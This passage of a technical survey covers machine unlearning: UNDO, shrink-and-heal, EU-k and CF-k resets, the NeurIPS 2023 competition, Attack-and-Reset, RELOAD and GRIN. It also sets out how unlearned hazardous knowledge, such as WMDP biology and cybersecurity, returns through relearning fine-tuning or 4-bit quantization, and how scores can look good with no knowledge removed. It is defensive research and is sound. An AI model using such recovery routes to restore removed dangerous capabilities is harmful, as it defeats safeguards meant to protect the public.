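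*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a design close to the oracle-matching experiment, but with a real pretrained student. The teacher is one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, and the student is Zephyr-7B, which still has its original weights and knowledge of biology. The student trains to match the teacher on prompts from WMDP's biology forget corpus. The comparison model is a copy of Zephyr unlearned with RMU. The test for forgetting omits the answer options from the prompt and checks to which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length. This makes it harder to score well by eliminating implausible options.

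The attack in that design is four passes of fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It tests whether harmless training brings the biology back, which is useful to know about a model that customers will adapt to their own purposes, but it doesn't test how the student would respond to training on biology texts. Lee and colleagues' result with Korean suggests that the student would relearn the biology quickly, because its weights were never damaged.

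In one experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, Zhong and colleagues, who developed DUET, replaced their prompted teacher with a model unlearned by gradient ascent. The student's overlap with the correct Harry Potter answers fell from 40.0 to 19.5, but its overlap on other questions also fell, from 84.3 to 42.9, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. A teacher damaged by unlearning can evidently pass much of that damage to its student, which supports Lee and colleagues' preference for teachers that keep their general ability. This experiment involved no fresh or shrunken weights and no relearning attack.

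### Shrinking towards an earlier checkpoint

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, also shrink a model's weights and then repair the model. Their setting is easier because the model only has to unlearn part of a small fine-tuning dataset, such as TOFU, and the weights from before the fine-tuning are still available. They can therefore shrink the weights towards those earlier values, whereas UNDO shrinks them towards zero.

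Write $\theta_b$ for the earlier weights, $\theta_0$ for the fine-tuned ones, and $\tau = \theta_0 - \theta_b$ for the change between them. Luong and Chen assume that the model's outputs depend linearly on this change. The change then splits into a part $P_r\tau$ that the retain set supports and a remainder $(I - P_r)\tau$ that only the forget set taught. Shrinking by a fraction $\rho$ removes that fraction of both parts. Retraining on the retain set restores the first part in full and leaves the second alone, so the result is

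$$\theta_0 - \rho\,(I - P_r)\,\tau.$$

The oracle is $\theta_0 - (I - P_r)\tau$, so one round of shrinking and repair covers a fraction $\rho$ of the distance to it. Suppose fine-tuning moved two weights by 3 and 4, and the retain set supports only the first change. With $\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}$, shrinking reduces the changes to 1.5 and 2, and repair restores the first to 3. The result, at 3 and 2, is halfway from the fine-tuned model, at 3 and 4, to the oracle, at 3 and 0.

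A real network isn't linear, so Luong and Chen checked this on Llama-3.2-1B with half the change removed and 32 steps of repair. After scaling the effect by $1/\rho$, they recovered about 80% of the true difference between the fine-tuned model and the oracle on the forgotten answers. But the procedure also changed the model's predictions about authors it had never seen, and doubling the repair steps did not fix that. They therefore discard the shrunken model and use its predictions only to compute targets for distilling the fine-tuned model. They report that the final model stays close to the oracle even under relearning attacks.

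This supports the idea behind UNDO, since shrinking and selective repair can separate the effect of the forget data from the rest of what the model learned. It may also help explain the weak result on Gemma. In the linear theory, shrinking by a quarter removes only a quarter of the unwanted part. The theory covers a short fine-tuning run, so it may not apply to knowledge acquired over 2 trillion tokens. But if something similar holds there, most of the hazardous knowledge that survived the unlearning would also survive UNDO at $\alpha = 0.25$.

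### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. In a 4-bit version, each weight can take only 16 values, usually spaced to fit the range of a small group of weights. People routinely quantize openly available models, which requires no further training, but doing so can undo unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which 4-bit quantization recovered up to 83% of the unlearned knowledge.

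The likely reason is that ordinary unlearning changes the weights very little. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, an original weight of 0.52 and an unlearned weight of 0.54 both round to 0.5, which erases the change. Some methods avoid the problem. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by altering a model's internal representations, found no consistent recovery on WMDP at 8 or 4 bits, though rounding to 4 bits somewhat reduced general ability.

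UNDO changes every weight by a quarter or more, but shrinking the weights doesn't protect against this, because shrinking a whole group of weights also shrinks the spacing between the permitted values. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the weight of 0.54 becomes 0.405 and the spacing becomes 0.075, so the weight still rounds to the fifth step above zero. Any protection has to come from the way distillation changes the weights relative to one another. Nobody seems to have measured how large those changes are in Gemma, or to have tested an UNDO model after quantization. The only published test of perturbing a pretrained model's weights after UNDO seems to be the 5% shrinkage in Lee and colleagues' own attacks.

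## Reinitializing the last layers and retraining them

UNDO damages every layer of a network. Older work on image classifiers resets only some layers and leaves the rest unchanged. Its usual goal is record deletion, for example when people ask a company to delete their photographs. A small classifier trains so quickly that researchers can retrain it without those photographs and use the result as the oracle.

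Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, proposed two simple baseline methods. Both freeze the early layers and train only the last $k$ layers, using the retain set but not the forget set. *Exact-unlearning the last k layers* (EU-k) first resets those layers to random values, then repeats the original training procedure on them. *Catastrophically forgetting the last k layers* (CF-k) keeps their trained values and fine-tunes them for half as long, relying on catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose what it learned from data it is no longer trained on.

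Goel and colleagues chose the last layers because the early layers of an image classifier mostly detect generic features, while the later ones are more specific to the training data. The early layers also take the most computation, so freezing them should save time.

### Ten layers out of twenty

The first test trained ResNet-20, a small classifier, on five classes of tiny photographs and used one whole class as the forget set. EU-1 and CF-1 retrained only the final layer, and EU-10 and CF-10 retrained the last ten.

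| | Deleted class still recognized (training images) | Deleted class still recognized (new images) | Error on all test images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.0% | 97.3% | 16.3% | |
| CF-1 | 18.3% | 12.3% | 30.9% | 4.4 s |
| EU-1 | 9.6% | 4.3% | 31.9% | 9.4 s |
| CF-10 | 15.6% | 9.3% | 29.4% | 5.2 s |
| EU-10 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 32.6% | 10.8 s |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.5% | 12.3 s |

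The test error rises because the test set still includes images of the deleted class, and a model that has forgotten that class should misclassify them. By these measures EU-10 is almost identical to the retrained model, but producing it took 87% as long as retraining.

Half the layers is much more than half the weights. In the standard ResNet-20 design, a convolution with $c_{\text{in}}$ input channels and $c_{\text{out}}$ output channels has $9\,c_{\text{in}}c_{\text{out}}$ weights, and the number of channels grows from 16 to 32 to 64 through the network. The last ten layers are three convolutions with 32 channels, six that produce 64 channels, and the final classifier:

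$$3 \times 9 \times 32^2 + \left(9 \times 32 \times 64 + 5 \times 9 \times 64^2\right) + (64 \times 5 + 5) = 230{,}725.$$

The whole network has about 268,000 such weights, so EU-10 replaces 86% of them. EU-1 replaces only the 325 in the classifier, about 0.1%, yet it took 76% as long as full retraining, probably because every image has to pass through all the frozen layers each time the classifier trains on it. A developer could avoid most of this work by computing the frozen layers' outputs once and storing them, as long as the images stay the same throughout training.

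### Why "exact" unlearning is inexact

Deleting a whole class is an easy test because a new final layer that never trains on airplanes is not trained to output "airplane", whatever information about them remains in the frozen layers. Goel and colleagues therefore designed a harder test, the *interclass confusion test*. They swapped the labels of 2,000 cat photographs and 2,000 dog photographs in the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with ten classes. After training a classifier on the corrupted set, they used each method to unlearn the 4,000 mislabeled photographs.

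The classifier was ResNet-110, a deeper version of ResNet-20. Before unlearning, it mistook a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat in 3,016 of the 4,000 photographs. CF-10 reduced this number to 1,226 and CF-50 to 569. A model retrained without the mislabeled photographs still got 390 wrong, because some cats look like dogs. CF-10 removed about 68% of the errors beyond those 390, and CF-50 about 93%.

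CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, was harder. The test swapped the labels of 400 images of maple and oak trees. CF-10 removed only about 21% of the excess confusion, while CF-50 again removed 93%. In the standard ResNet-110 layout, the last 10 layers hold about 19% of the weights and the last 50 about 83%.

EU-k gave results close to CF-k's in this test, so the confusion that remained must have come from the frozen layers. A network with frozen early layers $\phi$ and new final layers $g$ computes

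$$f(x) = g(\phi(x)).$$

The new $g$ is trained only on the retain set, but $\phi$ was trained on the whole dataset, including the photographs to be deleted. "Exact" therefore refers only to how the last $k$ layers are treated, and the complete model is only approximately unlearned.

Suppose the early layers reduce each photograph to a single number, near 0.1 for most cats and near 0.9 for most dogs. During the original training, one photograph of a cat was mislabeled "dog", and the early layers learned to give it 0.9. EU-1 freezes these layers, discards the final layer and trains a new one on correctly labeled photographs. The new layer learns to classify anything above 0.5 as a dog. It classifies the mislabeled cat as a dog, even though that photograph wasn't in its training data, because the frozen layers still give it 0.9.

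Goel and colleagues could still detect leftover information after EU-k had retrained almost 30% of a network's layers. After it had retrained the last half of the layers, they could not tell whether most of the information was gone or their test was too weak to find it. Stopping the original training early reduced memorization, and so did training on composite images made from pieces of several photographs. When they combined the two, unlearning 10 layers worked almost as well as unlearning 50 layers of a model trained with neither.

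Resetting the layers may still be useful even if it gives nearly the same result as fine-tuning them, because this test measures only outputs. The oracle-matching experiment found that models with nearly identical outputs can relearn at very different speeds. Goel and colleagues deliberately avoided measuring relearning time because it depends on the learning rate and on an arbitrary threshold for having relearned, which makes it hard to compare methods that train differently. Lee and colleagues later reduced that problem by attacking every model at the same ten learning rates.

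### Two later audits

Many unlearning papers use a weak membership inference attack that applies the same rule to every photograph to decide whether it was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built a separate rule for each photograph.

They trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. With each unlearning method, they made a separate copy of every classifier forget each of 40 different sets of 200 photographs, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. For each photograph, they could compare 128 models that had learned and unlearned it with 128 that had never seen it. They fitted a bell curve to each group's confidence in the correct label, and assigned a new model to the group whose curve better fitted its confidence.

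Before any unlearning, both kinds of attack were right a little over 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The separate rules did much better than the single rule against every unlearning method, including EU-k and CF-k. CF-k hardly changed the risk for most of the forgotten photographs, although Hayes and colleagues caution that they tested only one value of $k$. The other methods generally lowered the risk for a large share of the photographs, but every method raised it for some. Several methods, including CF-k, also left many of the *retained* photographs more exposed than before, perhaps because extra training on them increases memorization.

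Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, looked for traces of deleted photographs in the model's response to slightly altered copies. For a deleted photograph $x$ with label $y$, they compare an unlearned model $m$ with a retrained model $a$ on random small alterations $x'$:

$$r = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}.$$

If the unlearned model labels 60 of 100 altered copies correctly and the retrained model labels 40 correctly, then $r = 1.5$. Values above 1 indicate *residual knowledge*, meaning that the unlearned model recognizes altered copies of a photograph better than a model that never trained on it. They found residual knowledge in many existing unlearning methods. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the deleted photographs showed it under alterations too small for a person to notice.

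EU-k did poorly in their experiments even on unaltered photographs. To delete half of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 classifier, they applied EU-k and CF-k to its last five layers, which hold about three quarters of the weights in the standard design.

| | Error on deleted photographs | Error on test photographs | Passes needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-k | 0.0% | 5.6% | 1.0 |
| EU-k | 1.1% | 7.0% | 4.3 |
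| Retrained from scratch | 9.5% | 6.7% | 17.3 |

After EU-k replaced most of the network, the model still recognized nearly 99% of the deleted photographs, compared with about 90% for the retrained model. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the layers that EU-k and CF-k do not change. The retain set may also contribute, because it still contains the other half of the class and so trains the new layers to recognize that class.

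The last column gives the results of a small relearning test, which measured how many passes of fine-tuning it took to bring the loss on the deleted photographs to within 5% of the original model's loss. EU-k took about four times as long to relearn as CF-k, which trained the same layers without resetting them. So the reset may slow relearning even where it makes little difference to the outputs. The evidence is weak, though, because the EU-k figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 3.4 passes. EU-k also relearned about four times as fast as the retrained model, and some of that difference must be because EU-k had forgotten so little before the test.

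Fine-tuning the whole network with SCRUB also slowed relearning in this experiment. SCRUB trains the network to match the original model's predictions on retained photographs and to move away from them on deleted ones. The resulting network had still not relearned the deleted photographs after 30 passes, longer than the retrained model took. A lack of knowledge about the photographs therefore can't fully explain its resistance. SCRUB may have pushed the network away from the right answers, as GradDiff does to a language model.

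### The 2023 unlearning competition

Resets became much more popular in late 2023, in a public competition attached to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of the competition, which drew 1,121 teams.

The task was to make a ResNet-18 classifier forget some of the people in its training data. The classifier estimated a person's age group from a photograph of their face, and the forget set was about 2% of the training images. Competitors submitted code without seeing the images or the models. The organizers ran each submission 512 times and allowed eight hours in total. Each run therefore had about 56 seconds, roughly a fifth of the time needed to retrain the classifier.

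Like UNDO, most of the leading entries first damaged the model and then repaired it by training it on the data to be kept. Five of the top eight teams reset layers or individual weights.

| Team and place | What it reset | How it repaired the model |
|---|---|---|
| Kookmin, 2nd | 30% of the convolutional weights, chosen by gradient | Fine-tuning on the retain set, with a tenth of the usual update for convolutional weights it had not reset |
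| Sebastian, 4th | The smallest 99% of the weights in the convolutional and final layers | Fine-tuning on the retain set while matching how uncertain the original model was about each image |
| Amnesiacs, 6th | The first convolution and the final layer | Three passes of distillation from the original model on separate validation images, then three passes on the retain set |
| Sun, 7th | The final layer | Several rounds of adding noise to random layers and fine-tuning them, then ordinary fine-tuning |
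| Forget, 8th | A random selection of layers, repeatedly | Distillation from the original model after each reset, using retained images with added noise |

The Kookmin team computed the gradient of a loss like GradDiff's and, surprisingly, reset the weights with the smallest gradients. One possible explanation is that the gradients of the forget and retain terms cancel out for a weight on which both sets depend equally. Resetting such a weight and retraining it on the retain set alone would then remove the forget set's contribution to it.

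The two layers that Amnesiacs reset hold only about 0.1% of the weights in a standard ResNet-18, while Sebastian replaced 99% of the weights in the layers it treated. But Sebastian kept the largest 1%, which probably preserved enough of the original network's structure to allow a quick repair.

Amnesiacs and Forget both distilled from the original model, which had not undergone unlearning. This would defeat the purpose of Unlearn-and-Distill, but it is less of a problem in record deletion, because the original model's general ability to estimate ages is worth copying and neither team used its predictions on the deleted photographs. Its predictions on other images could still carry some information about the deleted ones, as in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiment with memorized sums.

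Some teams placed highly without resetting any weights. The winning team, Fanchuan, first trained the model to give uniform predictions on the forget set. It then pushed the model's predictions on forgotten images away from those on retained images, alternating this with fine-tuning on the retain set. The third-placed team, Seif, added random noise to the convolutional weights before fine-tuning.

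### How the competition measured forgetting

To test whether an observer could tell an unlearned model from one retrained without the forget set, the organizers compared 512 models of each kind. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded and rescaled the probability that each model gave to the correct age group. They then looked for the cutoff, or pair of cutoffs, that best separated the two kinds of model.

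A cutoff makes two kinds of error. Let $p$ be the fraction of unlearned models it mistakes for retrained ones, and $q$ the fraction of retrained models it mistakes for unlearned ones. The organizers combined them into

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-p}{q},\; \ln\frac{1-\delta-q}{p}\right\},$$

where $\delta$ is a small fixed tolerance. Pure guessing gives $p = q = 0.5$ and, if we ignore $\delta$, an $\hat\varepsilon$ of 0. If the best cutoff has $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$, the two terms are $\ln(0.9/0.2) \approx 1.50$ and $\ln(0.8/0.1) \approx 2.08$, so $\hat\varepsilon$ is 2.08.

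Each photograph's points halved with every 0.5 increase in its $\hat\varepsilon$. The photograph in the example is four steps above the best level, so it earns a sixteenth of the maximum. The forgetting score is the average of these points over all the forgotten photographs. The organizers multiplied it by two ratios of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's, one for the retain set and one for the test set, to get the final score.

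After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues ran a more thorough analysis with 1,024 models of each kind. Sebastian had the highest forgetting score, but its score fell the most when adjusted for accuracy, as one might expect from a method that resets 99% of the weights. Forget had the second-highest forgetting score and left very few photographs with an $\hat\varepsilon$ above 4, so it did well even on the difficult cases. Kookmin kept high accuracy on the retain set but did worse on new images. Several leading entries beat five published methods on both the forgetting score and the final score.

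That comparison favors the competitors, who developed their methods by watching this score on a public leaderboard. The organizers helped the published methods somewhat by tuning them on the same score. They also tested both groups on a dataset of handwritten characters. Only some of the leading entries kept their advantage there, but Sebastian was by far the best method with its original settings.

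A random reset may also raise a method's score for a reason unrelated to removing information. The measure compares how 512 models vary, and retrained models vary because each starts from different random weights. During the competition, every unlearning run started from the same trained model, so a method that always made nearly the same changes could not reproduce that variation. Resetting weights at random supplies some of it. The organizers found that using a single starting model underestimated Fanchuan, the most deterministic entry. When they ran the methods from many different original models, Fanchuan's score rose, while the ranking was otherwise stable.

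The organizers didn't test relearning, since they never fine-tuned an unlearned model on the forget set, and they examined only one number per photograph. That may be enough for record deletion. A model retrained without the deleted people still estimated the correct age group for 85.6% of their photographs, because it had learned about ages from everyone else. It would presumably learn the rest quickly too. But the competition scores are weak evidence about whether a reset would keep a dangerous capability from returning.

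### What changes in a language model

All of these resets were in image classifiers. Hayes and colleagues extended their audit to PaLM 2, a Google language model, but only for two gradient-based fine-tuning methods, neither of which protected the forgotten text well. Applying EU-k to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, raises several difficulties.

The word "last" is less helpful for transformers. In ResNet-20, the final half of the layers holds most of the weights, but in many transformers the layers are all the same size. The Gemma design also uses one matrix both to represent incoming tokens and to score possible next tokens, so that matrix is both the first layer and the last. In Lee and colleagues' bilingual model, it holds most of the parameters. Resetting it would erase the model's representation of every English word, while keeping it would preserve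 the representation of every Korean word, even if a developer reset all the other layers.

EU-k may also miss knowledge stored in layers before the ones it resets. Even in a classifier, information about mislabeled cats was outside the last ten layers. A language model that has learned virology probably uses many layers to recognize the terms, connect them and choose the next word. If a developer reset only the later layers, an attacker might need to rebuild only the last part of that process. UNDO's shrinkage avoids this problem by damaging the early layers too.

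Repair is the greatest expense. EU-k repeats the original training procedure on the retain set, which took seconds for a small classifier. For a language model, the retain set is the filtered pretraining corpus. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training on $D$ tokens takes $2PD$ operations to compute the outputs and $4PD$ to compute the updates. If the layers to retrain hold a fraction $f$ of the weights, and all of them come after the frozen ones, the cost relative to full retraining is

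$$\frac{2PD + 4fPD}{6PD} = \frac{1 + 2f}{3}.$$

Retraining the last half of the layers would take 67% of the compute of training from scratch, and retraining the last tenth would still take 40%. Storing the frozen layers' outputs would work well for a few thousand photographs, but it is impractical for trillions of tokens because each token needs a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers.

A developer could stop retraining much sooner, as the competition entries did, or repair the new layers by distilling from an unlearned teacher, which would also remove the need to filter the corpus. Researchers could conveniently test distillation on the bilingual model by resetting its later layers, distilling until its English recovered, and running the relearning attack that Lee and colleagues used on UNDO. Comparing this method with UNDO at equal compute would show whether destroying some layers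 completely works better than partly damaging all of them.

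## Resetting only the weights tied to the forget data

UNDO damages every weight and EU-k resets whole layers, so both destroy a lot that the developer wants to keep and then has to rebuild. If the unwanted capability depended on a limited, identifiable set of weights, the developer could reset or add noise to only those, and a short repair would then be enough.

Partial resetting works only if the chosen weights do little besides support the unwanted capability. Otherwise, repairing the model will still take a long time. The search must also find most of the weights that support the capability, because an attacker can use the missed weights to restore it. Attack-and-Reset, RELOAD and GRIN all search with gradients, which measure how much a loss would change if a weight moved slightly, but they use different gradient criteria to choose which weights to damage.

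### Choosing filters with adversarial noise

In *Attack and Reset for Unlearning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2024) applied Attack-and-Reset, a method for image classifiers, to two ResNet-18 networks trained on photographs of faces. One network estimated a person's age group, and its forget set was 1,500 of the 10,025 training photographs. The other classified celebrities as male or female, young or old, and smiling or not, and its forget set was 10,135 of 25,846 photographs.

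The method first computes *adversarial noise* for each forgotten photograph, a faint pattern that makes the classifier's answer worse. Starting from the photograph $x_0$ with label $y$, it repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t + s\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

seven times. Each step moves every pixel by $s$, two of the 255 brightness levels, in the direction that raises the loss. The clipping keeps each pixel within eight levels of its original value. The noise is the difference between the final image and the photograph, and it faintly traces the outline of the face, the hair and the background.

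The second stage runs the photograph and its noise through the classifier separately and compares their gradients at each convolutional filter, a small block of weights that detects one local pattern. Jung and colleagues infer that a filter with similar gradients responds to features the photograph shares with its noise, so they treat it as tied to the forget set. They reset the half of the filters with the smallest gradient differences, then fine-tune the network on the retain set for ten passes.

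This score uses only the photographs to be forgotten, so it may not distinguish a filter that detects features most faces share, such as outlines and hair, from one that has memorized a few particular faces.

Jung and colleagues tested forgetting with a membership inference attack, which would be right half the time if the classifier responded to the forgotten photographs the same way as to photographs it was never trained on.

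| | Age: test accuracy | Age: attack's distance from 50% | Celebrities: test accuracy | Celebrities: attack's distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 59.1% | 18.5 points | 91.1% | 3.2 points |
| SCRUB | 52.3% | 1.6 points | 89.9% | 3.0 points |
| Resetting a random half | 56.5% | 1.5 points | 90.0% | 2.4 points |
| Attack-and-Reset | 59.3% | 0.6 points | 90.3% | 2.0 points |
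| Retrained from scratch | 40.3% | 6.0 points | 87.6% | 3.0 points |

A random reset also beat SCRUB on every measure in the table, so resetting any half of the network provides much of the benefit. On a combined score for accuracy and forgetting, averaged over both networks, SCRUB got 83.2, the random reset 84.7 and Attack-and-Reset 86.1. Choosing filters by their ordinary gradient on the forgotten photographs, without adversarial noise, gave 85.9, so the noise added about 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs.

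The attack's accuracy was further from 50% on the retrained networks than on the networks treated with Attack-and-Reset, even though the retrained networks had never seen the forgotten photographs. The attack must be detecting something besides memory, perhaps a difference between the two groups of photographs. It also applies the same rule to every photograph, and Hayes and colleagues found that kind of attack too weak.

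Jung and colleagues report that Attack-and-Reset ran about 2.2 times as fast as SCRUB. They describe the reset parameters as "unlearnable", but they did not fine-tune the networks on the forgotten photographs to test how quickly the networks would relearn them.

### RELOAD: scoring weights without the forget set

Most unlearning methods need the forget set, so a company has to keep someone's data in order to remove its influence. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, designed RELOAD so that the company can delete the data at once. At the end of training it stores the gradient of the loss over the whole training set, which takes one number per weight. The total loss is a sum over examples, so subtraction later recovers the gradient for the deleted ones:

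$$g_{\text{forget}} = g_{\text{all}} - g_{\text{retain}}.$$

If a weight's stored gradient is 1.0 and the retain set accounts for 0.7, the deleted examples account for 0.3.

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent along $g_{\text{forget}}$, which slightly raises the loss on the deleted data. It can take only one, because the stored gradient is valid only at the original weights. It also gives each weight $k$ a *knowledge value*,

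$$\mathrm{KV}_k = \frac{|g_{\text{forget},k}| + \epsilon}{|g_{\text{all},k}| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. RELOAD then reinitializes the weights with the *lowest* values, up to a chosen quantile, and fine-tunes the network on the retain set until it converges. The reasoning is that a relatively small forget gradient means training has already fitted the weight closely to the deleted examples.

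This reading is doubtful for a fully trained network, where $g_{\text{all}}$ is close to zero for every weight. The weights with the smallest forget gradients then get the lowest knowledge values. Some of these weights may fit the deleted examples perfectly, but others may have no effect on them.

The reset matters in practice. In a test on photographs of house numbers, Newatia and colleagues made a ResNet-18 classifier forget the digit 8. After the ascent step, the classifier still labeled a picture of an 8 as 8. After the reset, it labeled the picture as 2, but it was also giving nearly every picture the same label, and it had to be fine-tuned to distinguish the other digits again.

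RELOAD's results on image classifiers are strong by output measures. On a collection with a hundred classes, a network retrained without a random tenth of the photographs recognized 74.9% of the removed ones. RELOAD came within 0.3 points of that figure in 12% of the retraining time, while EU-k was 17.9 points away. Across the image experiments, RELOAD took between about a tenth and three fifths of the retraining time. In another test, with 100 tampered training images, RELOAD largely corrected the classifier even when given only ten of them. This is closer to removing a learned behavior than to deleting records, because most of the tampered images stayed in the retain set.

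A large language model's full training gradient is impractical to store and use, so RELOAD works differently there:

1. The developer asks the model about the topic to forget and collects its answers.
2. A second language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, turns each answer into a study prompt meant to draw out everything the first model knows.
3. The first model's responses to these prompts serve as the forget data, and a small sample of the retain set serves as repair data.
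4. In a few selected layers, RELOAD divides each weight's gradient on the responses by its gradient on the repair data, takes one ascent step, and resets the weights with the lowest ratios.
5. The model trains on the repair data until it converges.

The company no longer needs the original text, but it does need to know and record what the model should forget.

Newatia and colleagues tested this version on TOFU's fictional authors. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the selected layers held 7% of the weights, and the quantile rule made only some of those weights candidates for resetting. The run took eight minutes on one GPU. The reported amounts of repair data are hard to reconcile. They give less than 0.025% of the retain set, which would be a single example out of TOFU's roughly 4,000, but elsewhere they give a maximum of 195 examples.

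The main measure of forgetting is a $p$-value from a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's answers with those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference. When forgetting 1% of the authors, RELOAD scored 0.40, compared with 0.003 before unlearning and 0.014 for GradDiff, and the model's general score rose slightly. However, 1% is only two authors and 40 questions, too few for the test to detect small differences.

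A method can get a nearly perfect forget score without removing any knowledge from the model's weights. ECO scored 0.99, the highest in the comparison, by corrupting prompts about the forgotten authors before the model processes them. It does not change the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets everything the model knew.

With 5% or 10% of the authors to forget, RELOAD still removed the answers but could not restore the model's other abilities. Newatia and colleagues suspect that the repair set must be at least as large as the set of questions to forget. Five percent of TOFU is 200 questions, just above their limit of 195. If they are right, forgetting more requires more repair data, which would be a serious constraint for a subject as large as virology.

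Their main experiments measure how closely the unlearned model's outputs match those of a retrained model, and their evaluation goals do not include resistance to relearning.

### GRIN: noise before unlearning

Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, give each weight the score

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{|g_{\text{forget},k}|}{|g_{\text{retain},k}| + \epsilon},$$

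with $\epsilon$ set to the 5th percentile of the retain gradients. A high score means that moving the weight would change the loss on the forget set a lot and the loss on the retain set only a little. GRIN selects the weights with the *highest* scores, adds Gaussian noise to them, and then runs an ordinary unlearning method that updates only the selected weights.

A trained model already has a low loss on both the forget and retain sets, so its gradients are small, and Anjarlekar and Pombra argue that this makes unlearning hard to start. GRIN therefore adds noise before unlearning, which raises the loss and makes the gradients larger. UNDO instead adds noise after unlearning, to destroy what unlearning left behind.

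They call the noise small, but they tried variances of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, which typically shift a weight by 0.01 to 0.1. In one of Llama-2-7B's square matrices, with 4,096 inputs and outputs, fresh Xavier weights would have a typical size of about 0.016, so the largest noise setting would be much larger than the selected weights. The selection is also broad, as they tried 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the weights, and the best share varied from task to task.

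Llama-2-7B was trained to refuse questions about a tenth of the authors in TOFU, in order to remove its knowledge of them. The rate at which its answers contained the key facts fell from 94.8% to 1.5% for these authors, but only from 95.6% to 93.3% for the others. Unlearning with all the weights and no noise gave 2.7% and 87.0%, so selecting weights preserved considerably more knowledge of the other authors here.

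Another measurement suggests that the forgotten facts were still in the model. *Keyword confidence* is the average probability that the model gives to the correct names and facts when scored on them directly. For the forgotten authors, it fell only from 0.971 to 0.948 after unlearning, even though the model had learned to refuse. With negative preference optimization (NPO) in place of refusals, GRIN's keyword confidence fell to 0.47, but the rate of correct facts about the *retained* authors also fell, to 34%.

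For WMDP's cybersecurity questions, they used Zephyr-7B and compared GRIN with other choices of weights.

| Weights updated | Cybersecurity, NPO | MMLU, NPO | Cybersecurity, GradDiff | MMLU, GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 58.5% | 45.0% | 58.5% |
| All | 28.2% | 57.1% | 25.2% | 58.0% |
| Random selection | 34.0% | 58.0% | 26.1% | 57.7% |
| Highest scores, no noise | 28.0% | 57.0% | 26.1% | 58.2% |
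| Highest scores with noise (GRIN) | 26.0% | 57.7% | 25.2% | 58.0% |

With NPO, GRIN had the lowest cybersecurity score and lost less than a point on MMLU. With GradDiff, it did no better than updating every weight, and choosing weights at random came within a point of it. On TOFU with 5% of the authors to forget, GRIN and random selection have identical reported scores on all ten measures of retained knowledge, which looks like a copying error.

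Updating only the last layers with GradDiff left the cybersecurity score at 45%. The experiment reset no weights, but its result adds to the doubts about applying EU-k to a language model.

GRIN did not save compute. On eight A100 data-center processors, scoring the weights took about two minutes and ten passes of unlearning took about 33 minutes. The same unlearning on randomly chosen weights took slightly less time. Each step still has to process the text through the whole network, so a targeted method saves compute mainly if it needs fewer steps. Anjarlekar and Pombra did not test relearning, but the high keyword confidence on TOFU suggests that the refusals would not last.

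### The same ratio, opposite choices

On language models, RELOAD and GRIN compute nearly the same ratio of forget gradient to retain gradient, but RELOAD resets weights with low ratios, while GRIN adds noise to weights with high ones. Suppose one weight has a forget gradient of 0.1 and a retain gradient of 0.5, while another has 0.6 and 0.2. Ignoring $\epsilon$, their ratios are 0.2 and 3, so RELOAD would reset the first weight before the second, and GRIN would add noise to the second before the first. Both methods get good forget scores, so such scores are little evidence of which method finds the weights that hold the knowledge.

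In the earlier toy model, with output $abx$ and trained weights $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, resetting the weight with the larger gradient makes the forgotten output easier to recover. Shortly before training finishes, the gradient for $a$ is five times the gradient for $b$, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. A rule that favors large gradients therefore resets $a$, say to 0.1. The output for $x = 1$ falls from 5 to 0.5, so the model appears to have forgotten, but because $b$ is still 5, one attack step at the earlier learning rate of 0.04 brings the output back to 5.0. A rule that favors small gradients resets $b$ to 0.1 instead. The output falls to 0.1, and the same attack step raises it only to 0.3.

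In this example, the large-gradient rule picks the weight that is easiest to restore. This doesn't prove that RELOAD's rule is better, because a network with billions of weights and a retain set to protect may behave differently. Finding out would require testing both rules with a relearning attack.

### Targeted noise for UNDO

The online discussion of UNDO also raised the hope of adding noise only to selected weights. Roger guessed that repairing a model after such targeted noise might take only 1% of the pretraining compute. For the bilingual model, that would be 20 million tokens, compared with about 700 million for UNDO at $\alpha = 0.6$.

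Another reader proposed finding the weights with circuit discovery, which looks for the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. The reader thought the search would only have to be better than random. A third reader, who works on unlearning, had found that making the updates more selective helped more than anything else he tried.

Attack-and-Reset and GRIN mostly did better than resetting randomly chosen weights, but often only slightly. Such a small advantage would hardly make the repair 35 times shorter, so beating random choice may be too low a standard.

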